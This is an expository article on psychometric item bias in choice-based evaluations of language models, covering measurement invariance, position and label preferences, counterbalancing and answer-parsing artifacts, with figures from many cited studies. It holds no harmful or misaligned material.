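# Model-specific sources of item bias in choice-based AI evaluations

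## What item bias means when the test-takers are language models

Evaluators compare the values and dispositions of AI language models much as psychologists compare those of people, by giving every model the same multiple-choice questions and counting the answers. This assumes that an answer means the same thing whichever model gives it. But a question may draw different answers from different developers' models for reasons unrelated to values, such as the letter printed beside an option or the software that extracts the answer from the reply. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, calls this defect item bias and has an exact account of it for groups of people, which fits language models only in part.

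Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas. One of these, D04, sets fairness against aggregate benefit, and the model has to reply with a single letter, A or B. Each model answered it 40 times, 20 times with the fair option under A and 20 times with it under B. When the labels were swapped, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed its letter on all 18 dilemmas, so it kept choosing the same action. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's most frequent letter was the same in both layouts on every dilemma, and it answered B on 95% of draws across the whole set. An evaluator who used only one layout would therefore have found the two models agreeing or disagreeing on D04 depending on the layout.

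The models may disagree because they weigh fairness differently, which is what the evaluator set out to measure, but other things could also explain the disagreement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash may favour the letter B. The dilemmas were in Korean, which one model may handle worse than the other. The researchers also reached the two models through different software, and the client they used for DeepSeek's model had a small output budget that left it little room to reason. The rule that turns a reply into a recorded choice may also have misread a reply.

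D04 is a choice item, meaning a question with a fixed set of answers from which the model must pick. The trait is the disposition, value or preference that the evaluator wants the item to measure. The keyed option is the answer that counts as showing more of the trait. If the trait is a preference for fairness, for example, the keyed option is the fair course of action, whichever letter it appears under. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their training lineage and usually much of their text-processing machinery. Item bias is a difference in how model families with equal levels of the trait answer an item.

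### Measurement invariance and its failure at one item

The formal condition goes back to the psychometrician William Meredith in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, carry it over to language models. Write X for the answers to the items, θ for the respondent's trait level and g for the group. Measurement invariance holds when

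F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ)

for every trait level and every group, where F is the distribution of the answers. Once an evaluator knows a respondent's trait level, in other words, the group adds nothing to the prediction of the answers.

Differential item functioning (DIF) is the failure of this condition at a single item. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, name model families among the groups that an analyst might compare. Their definition concerns correct answers; for a value item the keyed option takes that place. With X<sub>i</sub> = 1 when the respondent picks the keyed option on item i, the item shows DIF if

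P(X<sub>i</sub> = 1 | θ, g = 1) ≠ P(X<sub>i</sub> = 1 | θ, g = 0).

DIF is statistical evidence of possible item bias, but someone still has to judge whether its cause is irrelevant to the trait being measured. Truong and Koyejo give the example of a mathematics benchmark on which proprietary models do better at some items because they handle the typesetting code better, even though their mathematical reasoning is no stronger.

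A difference in average scores does not by itself show item bias. If one model family picks the fair option on 80% of items and another on 50%, the first may simply favour fairness more, in which case the questionnaire has worked. To identify bias, the evaluator has to compare models with equal levels of the trait. Nobody can observe the trait directly, so the evaluator has to match models using other items, which may also be biased. Equal averages do not rule out bias either. Many questionnaires include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement counts as less of the trait. As Sühr and colleagues note, a model that gives the same answer to every item on such a questionnaire scores near the middle of the scale, where human averages also tend to lie.

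*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) shows that habits of answering can drive much of the difference between models. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models a 300-item personality inventory with a near-even mix of forward-keyed items ("I worry about things") and reverse-keyed ones ("I keep my cool"). An anxious respondent should agree with the first kind and disagree with the second. Among some 21,000 people, average agreement with the two kinds of neuroticism item correlated at −0.82. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to such tendencies to answer regardless of content, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. These figures describe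 individual models, so they don't estimate item bias between model families, but they suggest that answering habits vary enough that they could produce it.

DIF can be uniform or non-uniform. It is uniform when the item favours the same group at every trait level. In a simulation, Truong and Koyejo made five of 30 items easier for one group by 0.8 on the log-odds scale. At an ability level where half of the other group gets such an item right, about 69% of the favoured group does. Truong and Koyejo call DIF non-uniform only when the item favours one group at low trait levels and the other at high levels, but psychometricians often use the term whenever the size of the gap depends on the trait level.

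A model family that always picks the same letter is a clear example of non-uniform item bias. Across the two layouts of D04 combined, it picks the fair option half the time, regardless of how much it values fairness. A family that responds to the content picks the fair option more often the more it values fairness. The item therefore makes the first family look fairer than content-following families at the same trait level when that level is low, and less fair when it is high.

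Some evidence suggests that items track traits with different strength in different model families. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) examines models that imitate individual survey respondents. It compares the factor loadings of 44 personality items, which measure how strongly answers to each item follow the trait. When four models from different developers imitated respondents based on their demographics, each pair of models differed significantly on 16 to 22 of the 44 loadings. The trait here belongs to the imitated person, so some of the difference may reflect how well each model imitates. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the same comparison between Llama and GPT models but does not carry it out, because no model's answers fitted the human trait model well enough.

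### From the item to the recorded choice

*The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such evaluations, divides the procedure into four stages: input, model, output and evaluation. Bias can enter at every stage, and D04 has more than four steps.

An item starts as text that presents two courses of action, each with an option label (a letter, number or symbol). Whatever the options say, a model may tend to pick the one in a certain place (a position preference) or the one with a certain label (a label preference). If A always comes first, researchers can't tell these preferences apart. Yes-or-no questions add a further complication because a model may also prefer affirmative or negative verdicts. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses a crossed set of rewordings to separate the model's stance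 from the effects of position and label and from any remaining preference for yes or no. A model that saw an item in training may also reproduce a memorised answer. Won and colleagues wrote their own dilemmas, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation for D04. It is a more serious worry for questionnaires that have circulated online for years.

The language of an item can affect how models answer it. When Won and colleagues repeated their dilemmas in English, the probability of choosing a given course of action changed by about 0.20 per item on average. Models can differ in their command of a language, and a translation can change the item itself. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the official versions of the 62-statement Political Compass questionnaire, acknowledges that its main design cannot separate the effect of the language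 from that of the questionnaire version. Language can have a large effect on single items even when they have a right answer. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) treats languages as the groups and finds significant DIF relative to English on an average of 48% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual set of mathematics problems.

The formatting around an item also differs between models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. A base model has learned only to continue text, while a chat-trained model has had further training on conversations in a fixed format, called the chat template, with special markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Developers use different templates, and an evaluator can apply the right one, the wrong one or none, so the same dilemma reaches each model family as a somewhat different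 string. The template usually also has a slot for a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. Won and colleagues shifted the choice probabilities of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.17 on average by adding a generic system prompt.

A program called a tokenizer then splits the wrapped text into tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often words or pieces of words. The letter B with a space before it is often a separate token from B alone, with its own probability. Model families also split text differently, so an answer in words may take one token in one family and three in another. *Lost in Translation* (2026) points out that the same content also takes very different numbers of tokens in different languages, which leaves likelihood-based scores in different units.

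Thinking mode, which lets some models write out reasoning before they answer, can change what an item measures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same letter across layouts on all 18 dilemmas through the client with the small output budget, but on 22% of them through DeepSeek's own interface with reasoning enabled. Both the client and the reasoning setting changed, so the drop cannot be attributed to reasoning alone.

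There are two main ways to read a model's answer. Log-probability scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, commonly to the letters A and B as the next token, and records the most probable option. Text scoring lets the model write a reply and extracts the chosen option with a search pattern, a trained classifier or a second language model. Some developers do not expose the probabilities, so their models can only be scored from text. The way answers are read can differ systematically between the groups being compared. Meyer and colleagues, for example, restricted the open models' output to permitted answers but used a search pattern on the proprietary models' replies.

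When replies are scored as text, an ordinary decision about how to code them can create a finding. Some replies are invalid responses, meaning refusals, hedges or text from which no choice can be extracted. The first parser that Won and colleagues used accepted an A or a B anywhere in the reply. On a dilemma between hedonism and discipline, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose in 26 of its replies. The parser found letters in those refusals and recorded them as choices, so it appeared that Haiku kept choosing the same letter on that item. The pattern disappeared under a stricter rule. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trace much of the prompt sensitivity on English benchmarks to rule-based scoring rather than to the answers themselves.

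### Where the analogy with human groups is weak

In human testing, an analyst might compare thousands of native speakers with thousands of non-native speakers, each drawn separately from a population. Model families have far fewer independent members. The nine models in the study by Won and colleagues come from five developers, and four of the nine are Anthropic's. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard but observe that many of them descend from very few pretrained ones. A hundred variants of one pretrained model provide much less information than a hundred unrelated respondents, and when a family has only one member, an analyst cannot separate the effect of the family from that of the model.

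Researchers have not settled what counts as a respondent. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) treats each model as one individual. Other researchers treat a model as a distribution of answers, or generate many respondents from it by assigning personas. This choice determines what "equal trait levels" refers to, and Sühr and colleagues complain that evaluators tend to make it ad hoc.

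The evaluator also picks the settings, which can differ between the groups being compared. Won and colleagues first ran each developer's models through a client typical of that developer. When they repeated the dilemmas through the developers' raw interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8's choice probabilities moved by 0.31 on average, and its preferred course reversed on four of the 18 dilemmas. GPT-5.5's probabilities moved by only 0.008, but they moved by about 0.25 when it was run through a third program, so its stability was specific to the first two access routes. Differences between model families in the original data may therefore be partly due to the clients.

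Such a shift counts as bias if the trait belongs to the trained model alone, because the client is then a nuisance variable. If the trait belongs to the model as people use it, including the client, a different client may bring a real difference in disposition. Won and colleagues decline to call the answers given with reasoning enabled the model's true values. They claim only that an answer that follows the option letter regardless of the content doesn't measure a value under any settings, which seems right.

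Control over the settings also has an advantage, which Sühr and colleagues stress. A researcher can change only one step, such as the order of the options, and observe the effect on the same model. A person who has answered D04 once remembers it the second time, whereas a model can answer it in every layout with no memory of the others.

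## Theory: how a habit of one model family becomes a difference on particular items

A model's preference for option A may stay the same from one question to the next, but it can push the model toward the keyed answer when that answer is A and away from it when it is B. These effects can then cancel out in the total score. A short equation for how a model chooses between two options predicts which items are affected most. It also explains why presenting every item in both orders (counterbalancing) can still leave a false difference between model families.

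### A choice model with nuisance terms

The equation uses log-odds. If a model picks the keyed option with probability P, the log-odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), measured in logits. P is 0.5 at 0 logits, 0.73 at 1 logit, and 0.27 at −1 logit.

A standard psychometric model, which *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fits to right and wrong answers on benchmarks, sets the log-odds equal to a(θ − b). Here θ is again the trait level. The item's location, b, is the trait level at which a respondent picks the keyed option half the time. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the log-odds rise with the trait. Adding three nuisance terms gives, for model m of family g on item i,

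log-odds of the keyed option = a<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>m</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>) + γ<sub>m</sub>s<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>m</sub>t<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>gi</sub>.

The position preference has strength γ, and s is +1 when the keyed option comes first and −1 when it comes second. The label preference has strength λ, and t is +1 when the keyed option is called A and −1 when it is called B. When A always comes first, s equals t, so only the sum γ + λ can be estimated. The last term, δ, covers anything else specific to one family on one item, such as a memorised answer.

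*DIAL* (2026) traces order terms of this kind to Davidson and Beaver's 1977 work on paired comparisons, and *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes one in a model of how language models judge each other's answers. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle items with up to ten options by giving each model its own list of position preferences. They warn that if an analyst omits these preferences, the trait and item estimates absorb them.

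When a model has to answer with a single token, the logit scale is exact. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and the usual sampling rule makes a token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The log-odds of A against B therefore equal the difference between their raw scores at a sampling temperature of 1, and any other temperature multiplies that difference by a constant. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that economists already use this form for human choices. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios and read the raw scores directly for the seven whose weights are public. The split of the score difference into a trait part and separate nuisance parts is still an assumption.

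### When the nuisance is the same on every item

If the keyed option always comes first, s is +1 for every item, and a position preference adds the same amount to the log-odds of each. If all items also have a discrimination of 1, a model with trait 0 and a 1-logit preference for first place gives the same probabilities as an unbiased model with trait 1. Adding items of the same kind cannot distinguish the two models. A preference for answering "yes" has the same effect on a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items. Unequal discriminations break the exact equivalence, because a real trait difference would shift the log-odds more on the more discriminating items, but distinguishing the models then depends entirely on the equation being correct.

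Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove a closely related result for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Such judges tend to prefer elaborate answers, so analysts try to estimate that preference and subtract it. But each answer has one fixed level of elaboration, so raising every answer's quality in proportion to its elaboration, and lowering the judge's preference for elaboration to match, leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Across 48 sets of real verdicts, the data gave no information about how to separate quality from this preference, and 26 times as many comparisons added none. The judges' position preference was easy to estimate because the same two answers appeared in both orders. Writing the same content in a terse and an elaborate version made the preference for elaboration estimable too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge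 that none of these findings would surprise a psychometrician.

The family-by-item term δ has the same weakness, because adding 1 logit to a family's δ on every item is indistinguishable from raising its trait by 1. An evaluator can estimate δ only after assuming something about it, usually that it is zero on certain items, which psychometricians call anchor items. If the anchors in fact favour a family by half a logit, the family's trait is estimated half a logit too high, and its δ on every other item half a logit too low.

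A preference causes item bias only if model families differ in γ or λ. If all families share it equally, it shifts every model by the same amount on a given item, so it behaves like a change in the item's location.

### When the keyed option moves

Suppose two models have trait 0 and answer ten items with location 0 and discrimination 1. The first model has no preference for any position or label, so it picks the keyed option with probability 0.50 on every item. The second adds 1 logit to option A, so it picks the keyed option with probability 0.73 when that option is A and 0.27 when it is B. The second model's habit is the same on all ten items, yet an analyst who compares the models item by item will find bias in its favour on the items keyed A and against it on the items keyed B.

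If 8 of the 10 items have the keyed answer in A, the second model's mean is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.64. An evaluator who converts that mean back to a trait level gets ln(0.64 / 0.36), or about 0.57 logits, although the true difference is zero. With 5 of the 10 in A, both models average 0.50, but every item is still biased by one logit in one direction or the other. A balanced key therefore removes the bias only from the total, and only at this trait level. The bias reappears if someone later drops a few items or reads the results of single items.

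This pattern appears in real benchmark records. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning items, where the keyed option is the correct answer. On the Web of Lies task, BgGPT got all 122 items right whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. The two models disagreed on every item, yet their total scores were close, at 122 and 128 out of 250. Less extreme cases are easier to miss. Two variants of Mistral 7B scored 109 and 113 on another 250-item task, but their accuracy differed by about 30 percentage points on items where A was correct and by about 35 points in the other direction on items where C was correct.

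Luo and colleagues then gave each model a separate term for each correct answer, 41 in all, and calculated what these terms contributed to its score. Two models with nearly equal totals, 3,253 and 3,239 correct, had average contributions of +0.84 and −1.30 logits. Removing the contributions moved the first from rank 396 to 814 and the second from 344 to 97. These moves depend on the convention used to centre the terms. The analysis centres each model's terms so that all 41 answers weigh equally, although some answers are correct far more often than others. Centring them over items instead would fit the data equally well, but every model's average contribution would be zero and no ranks would change. As before, a constant can be shifted between the trait and the nuisance without affecting the fit. Equal weights are an obvious neutral point with two labels, but much less so with 41 answers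 that include counts of objects. The terms may also reflect content, because questions whose answer is "Yes" may differ in substance from those whose answer is "No".

### When the options are nearly tied

The effect of a nuisance of fixed size in logits depends on the probability P that the model chooses a given option. A small shift in logits changes P by roughly the size of the shift times P(1 − P), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when P is 0.5. In the example, moving the keyed answer from B to A raises the second model's chance of picking it by 0.46 when the content of the options is evenly balanced. The increase is 0.22 if the content favours the keyed answer by 2 logits, and 0.04 if it does so by 4 logits.

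P(1 − P) also measures how much an answer reveals about the trait when all items have a discrimination of 1. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on choosing test items, therefore recommends items on which the respondent has about an even chance, but these are the items most exposed to position and label preferences. Value questionnaires contain many of them because a dilemma with an obvious answer reveals little about anyone's values.

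Buchanan and Foster's results with portfolios fit the prediction. They checked how often a model's likelier choice stayed in the same slot when the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both the higher return and the lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, and in 42% of comparisons where the two portfolios were equal according to the model's estimated preferences.

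### Averaging over both orders

Presenting each item in both orders cancels the position term if the evaluator averages the log-odds. With a trait of 2 and the same 1-logit preference for A, the log-odds of the keyed answer are 3 in one order and 1 in the other, which average to the true value of 2. Averaging the corresponding probabilities, 0.95 and 0.73, gives 0.84, which converts back to a trait of only about 1.67.

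The loss comes from the curve that links logits to probabilities. Without any preference, the model would pick the keyed answer with probability 0.88. An extra logit lifts that by 0.07, because there is little room left below 1, whereas a lost logit lowers it by 0.15. Averaging probabilities therefore pulls the estimate toward an even split, and the pull grows with the preference:

| True trait | Estimate from averaged probabilities, 1-logit preference | Estimate from averaged probabilities, 3-logit preference |
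|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.09 |

Two families with the same trait but different position preferences will thus get different scores even on a perfectly counterbalanced test, unless the trait is at the even point. The family with the stronger preference will look more moderate, and a family that always picks the same letter will look the most moderate. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) also treats position preference as a constant added to the score of one option, and notes that averaging over orders once works only when the model is sure enough of its choice.

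*Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge* (2025) describes both approaches for language-model judges. The first averages the probabilities from the two orders. The second keeps them separate and estimates a "home advantage" for one position as part of the model. Under the equation used here, only the second recovers the trait.

Log-odds are harder to average under text scoring. A single reply gives a choice but no probability, so the evaluator has to sample many replies and count. In the order where the true chance of the keyed answer is 0.95, 20 replies will all pick it about 38% of the time, and the estimated log-odds are then infinite. Averaging the raw proportions avoids the infinite values but introduces the shrinkage. If the evaluator sets the temperature to zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, and repeated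 sampling gives no information about how strong the preference is.

A better option is to fit the whole equation to the counts from all items together. Buchanan and Foster did this for models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interfaces gave them no probabilities. They collected 20 replies per presentation and used one common term for the advantage of label A. No single item then needs a finite estimate of its own, but the method assumes that the advantage is the same on every item. Using different methods for different models can create a false difference between them. If two models both had trait 2 and the same 1-logit preference, an evaluator who averaged log-odds for the first and reply proportions for the second would estimate their traits as 2 and 1.67.

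### Where the assumptions fail

The equation adds a fixed amount for position, but in Buchanan and Foster's data the amount depended on which portfolios were being compared. The average advantage of the first option, labelled A, ranged from −0.57 to +1.38 logits across the seven open models. Within one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, it was +0.30 on one set of portfolio pairs and about −0.99 on randomly drawn pairs. When the two portfolios were identical, the larger Qwen3-14B put over 99.9% of the two labels' combined probability on one label, which implies an average gap of more than 7 logits, compared with 1.38 on ordinary trade-offs.

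With such variation, any correction that estimates γ on some items and subtracts it on others fails, as does the single common term that text scoring relies on. Averaging log-odds over both orders still works, as long as the preference is equally strong in the two orders of the same item. Suppose instead that a model with trait 0 gains 1.5 logits when the keyed answer comes first and loses only 0.5 when it comes second. The average is 0.5, so the evaluator records a trait that isn't there. The error can't be detected from two orders alone, because two measurements always fit two unknowns (content and position) exactly. Crossing order with labels gives four measurements for three unknowns (content, position and label), so the extra measurement can be used to check whether the effects are additive.

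Fei and colleagues relax additivity in a different way. In their analysis of 189 models on 31,554 items, each model drifts toward its own fixed pattern of positions as an item gets harder for it. When they removed the separate, constant position preference, accuracy in predicting which option a model would choose fell only from 0.7070 to 0.7056. This is weak evidence that position preferences are unimportant, because the drift term also depends on position and could account for much of the same effect.

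Each item's discrimination is also assumed to be the same for every model. Buchanan and Foster found that a one-unit gain in estimated utility moved the score difference by 1.48 logits in Google's Gemma 4 31B and by 0.04 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. An evaluator who ignores such differences will mistake a sharper model for one with a more extreme trait. Fei and colleagues add a sharpness parameter for each model to prevent this.

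Finally, the equation has only one trait. For example, an item that sets fairness against aggregate benefit may also draw on deference to rules. A family that differs in deference will then show a family-by-item term that changing the labels or layout will not remove. In a separate analysis of 100 models, Luo and colleagues found that allowing further differences between models and items improved predictions of unseen answers, even after accounting for task and correct answer. The equation includes all such differences in δ as nuisance, although some may be real differences in what the models value.

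## Experiments that swap option order and labels

If the first option is always labeled A, reversing the answers shows only the combined effect of a model's position and label preferences. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports that some models avoided option D as the correct answer moved through all four positions. The paper acknowledges that this design cannot show whether the letter or the last position caused the avoidance.

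### Separating the letter from the place

To separate position preference from label preference, a researcher also has to print B above A, so a two-option question has four layouts. The position preference γ is half the difference between the average log-odds when the keyed option is first and when it is second. The label preference λ is half the difference between the average log-odds when the keyed option is labeled A and when it is labeled B.

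Suppose the content of two options doesn't affect a model's choice, but the model favours the first position by 1 logit and the letter B by 1 logit. When the first option is labelled A, these preferences cancel, and the model picks the keyed option half the time in either order. When the first option is labelled B, the model picks the keyed option 88% of the time if it comes first and 12% if it comes second. An evaluator who tested only the usual layout, with A first, would conclude that the model had no preference for either letter or position.

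A simpler test removes the labels, so the model has to answer with the text of an option. Any remaining bias should then be toward an option's position. This assumes that removing the labels changes nothing else, which later experiments give reason to doubt.

### Whether the letter or the place matters more

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tried both shuffling and removing option labels on older models. They gave 20 models knowledge questions with four or five options. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Meta's Llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was moved to A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was moved to D. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with the correct answers at C and worst with them at D.

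Zheng and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across items whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points. Shuffling the letters among the positions would have averaged out a preference for any position, but the bias only fell to 5.1. Removing the letters cut it to 1.0. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the models mainly favoured certain letters.

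Some models did not fit this conclusion. In Llama-2-13B, removing the letters raised the spread from 7.5 to 9.6 points on MMLU, and from 6.0 to 11.5 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. In Llama-2-70B, it rose from 4.1 to 4.9 and from 2.3 to 3.0 on the same two sets. On a third set, CommonsenseQA, it fell in both models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the label and position preferences may have been cancelling out, as in the example above. But removing the letters also changed how the open models' answers were chosen, from the probability of each letter to the likelihood of each option's full text, adjusted for length. Llama-2-13B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 62.9% to 53.0% under this method, and a model that is less sure of the content can be swayed more by an irrelevant preference.

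Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, independently varied the letters and positions of answer options on questions with no right answer. They used 25 questions from a US census survey, on topics such as sex and health insurance. For each question, they tested 3,000 random combinations of option order and letters on several series of older open models, including GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. The models showed significant letter and position preferences on most questions. Both preferences tended to be weaker in larger models, but the position preference weakened more, and the letter preference remained common at every size.

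Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour the label A because "A" is a common first word in English sentences. When they replaced the label B with I, which starts sentences even more often, small models favoured I instead of A. They then tried letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N. With these labels, significant label preferences became somewhat less common, but position preferences became much stronger in models of all sizes.

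The two preferences therefore do not simply add up, although the equation in the previous section assumes they do. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports a similar shift in models that write questions instead of answering them. Without letters, these models put the correct answer first more often. If removing the letters strengthens the position preference, Zheng and colleagues' removal test overstates how strong that preference was with letters. This would support their conclusion about GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed little position preference even without letters. It would also offer another explanation for the Llama-2 results, because removing the letters may have created some of the extra bias.

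Results from newer models give less support to the letter explanation. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave models the answer options from Ukraine's examination for judges without the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option about 9% of the time with Latin letters, 10% with Cyrillic letters and 9% with digits. An aversion specific to the letter A would have disappeared when the labels changed. But Ovcharov replaced the labels without shuffling them, so the first option always had the first symbol of a series. The experiment therefore can't separate an aversion to such symbols from an aversion to the first position. The labels did affect how often Sonnet picked the last option, which was 42% of the time with Latin letters, 48% with Cyrillic letters and 31% with digits.

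How much a model is swayed by an option's letter or its position also depends on the task. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) changes letters and order separately, but only in models already trained to reduce both preferences. On JudgeBench, where a model decides which of two answers is correct, 79.0% of verdicts were consistent when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. On PreferenceBench, another judging task, the figures were 62.8% and 66.9%. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) asked nonsense questions to remove the influence of content. The models they tested differed in how much they followed the letter, the position or the pattern of correct answers in worked examples shown beforehand.

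### How much models differ

Most large comparisons label the first option A, so they measure the preference for the label and the position together. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models from nine developers judge pairs of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark, with each pair shown in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. The models' share of first-answer choices differed from one half by as little as 0.002, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and as much as 0.192, for Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, a difference of 0.192 means that one position won about 69% of the verdicts.

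These figures measure the size of each preference but not its direction. If one judge leans toward the first position by 0.1 and another toward the second by 0.1, they get the same score but differ by 0.2 on any set of items whose keyed answer comes first. Repeating the test would not reveal the bias either. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased judge, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992.

Models from one developer often differed as much as models from different developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.013, so the larger model isn't always less biased. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning in both OpenAI models and several others, so the figures may not apply when those models reason first. Zheng and colleagues had also found no consistent pattern by size among Llama models trained on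 the same data. When models wrote questions in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to put it at B. When models answer questions, however, a comparison of two families may depend heavily on which model represents each.

Even one model's preference for the first or second option can change with the material. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five older models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, paper or film. Across the 27 runs with usable records, the rate of choosing the first description ranged from 0.109, for GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries, to 0.923, for Llama 3.1 70B judging Mixtral's product descriptions. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the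 items in a run, with a median of 40%.

Llama 3.1 70B followed the order on 72% of product items when one description was its own, but on only 26% when another model had written that description. It chose its own text on 83% of the items that were decided by content, but in only 63% of all its choices. The equation predicts this pull toward an even split, which here affected some texts far more than others. However, a single run may not characterise a model well. In two runs of the same film comparison on the same day, GPT-3.5 chose the first description 11% of the time in one and 49% in the other.

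Small samples make it easy to overstate differences between judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that the answer shown first won a majority on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini as judge and on 17 of 29 with GPT-4.1-mini. Only the first result differs significantly from an even split, and Yagubyan concludes that position bias varies between judges. But a difference of four questions out of 29 is too small to establish that these two judges differ.

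### The slot-sum test

Ovcharov hid the examination questions to test whether models could pick the correct answer from the options alone. A preference for one answer position can look like this ability. In the main set, 29% of the correct answers were at A. Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 92% of the items and scored 0.292, above the 0.25 expected from random guessing.

To remove this effect, Ovcharov took 400 items and put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn. Let q<sub>j</sub> be the share of items on which a model picks slot j. If the model ignores what the options say, moving the correct answer has no effect on its picks, so its accuracy with the correct answer in slot j is simply q<sub>j</sub>. The model picks one slot per item, which means that

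q<sub>1</sub> + q<sub>2</sub> + q<sub>3</sub> + q<sub>4</sub> = 1.

The four accuracies must therefore also sum to 1, however lopsided the preference, and their mean must be 0.25.

Amazon's Nova Pro had a sum of 1.085, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a very strong position preference, scoring 0.122 with the correct answer first and 0.650 with it last, but its sum was 1.427, so it also recognised some correct answers. A model can therefore have a strong position preference and still make substantial use of the content. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and a sum of 2.009.

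A sum of 1 doesn't prove that a model didn't use the options, though. A model that always picks the longest option will also have accuracies that sum to 1 if that option is correct a quarter of the time.

This matters more for trait items, which have a keyed option but no correct one. With two options, the sum is the chance of picking the keyed option when it comes first plus the chance when it comes second. Suppose a model picks the keyed (fair) option on half of the dilemmas and the other option on the rest, whatever the order. Its sum is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second, for an average of 1. A model that always answers A has a sum of 1 on every dilemma, so its average is also 1. The evaluator has to examine each item to tell the two models apart, and even then a sum of 1 may mean that the model is indifferent between the options.

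For the main set of 8,128 items, Ovcharov used a correction that took less computation. He calculated the accuracy that a model's slot choices would produce if they were unrelated to content, and subtracted it from the actual accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B, this calculated accuracy was 0.287, nearly all of its actual 0.292.

| Developer | Model | Picks of A / B / C / D (%) | Accuracy, question hidden | Expected from slot habit | Excess |
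|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 | 24 / 27 / 27 / 22 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 13 / 32 / 29 / 26 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 / 26 / 26 / 20 | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 / 20 / 30 / 42 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 / 44 / 22 / 19 | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 / 59 / 29 / 10 | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
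| DeepSeek | DeepSeek R1 | 12 / 24 / 29 / 35 | 0.257 | 0.242 | +0.015 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 8 / 28 / 31 / 33 | 0.237 | 0.240 | −0.003 |
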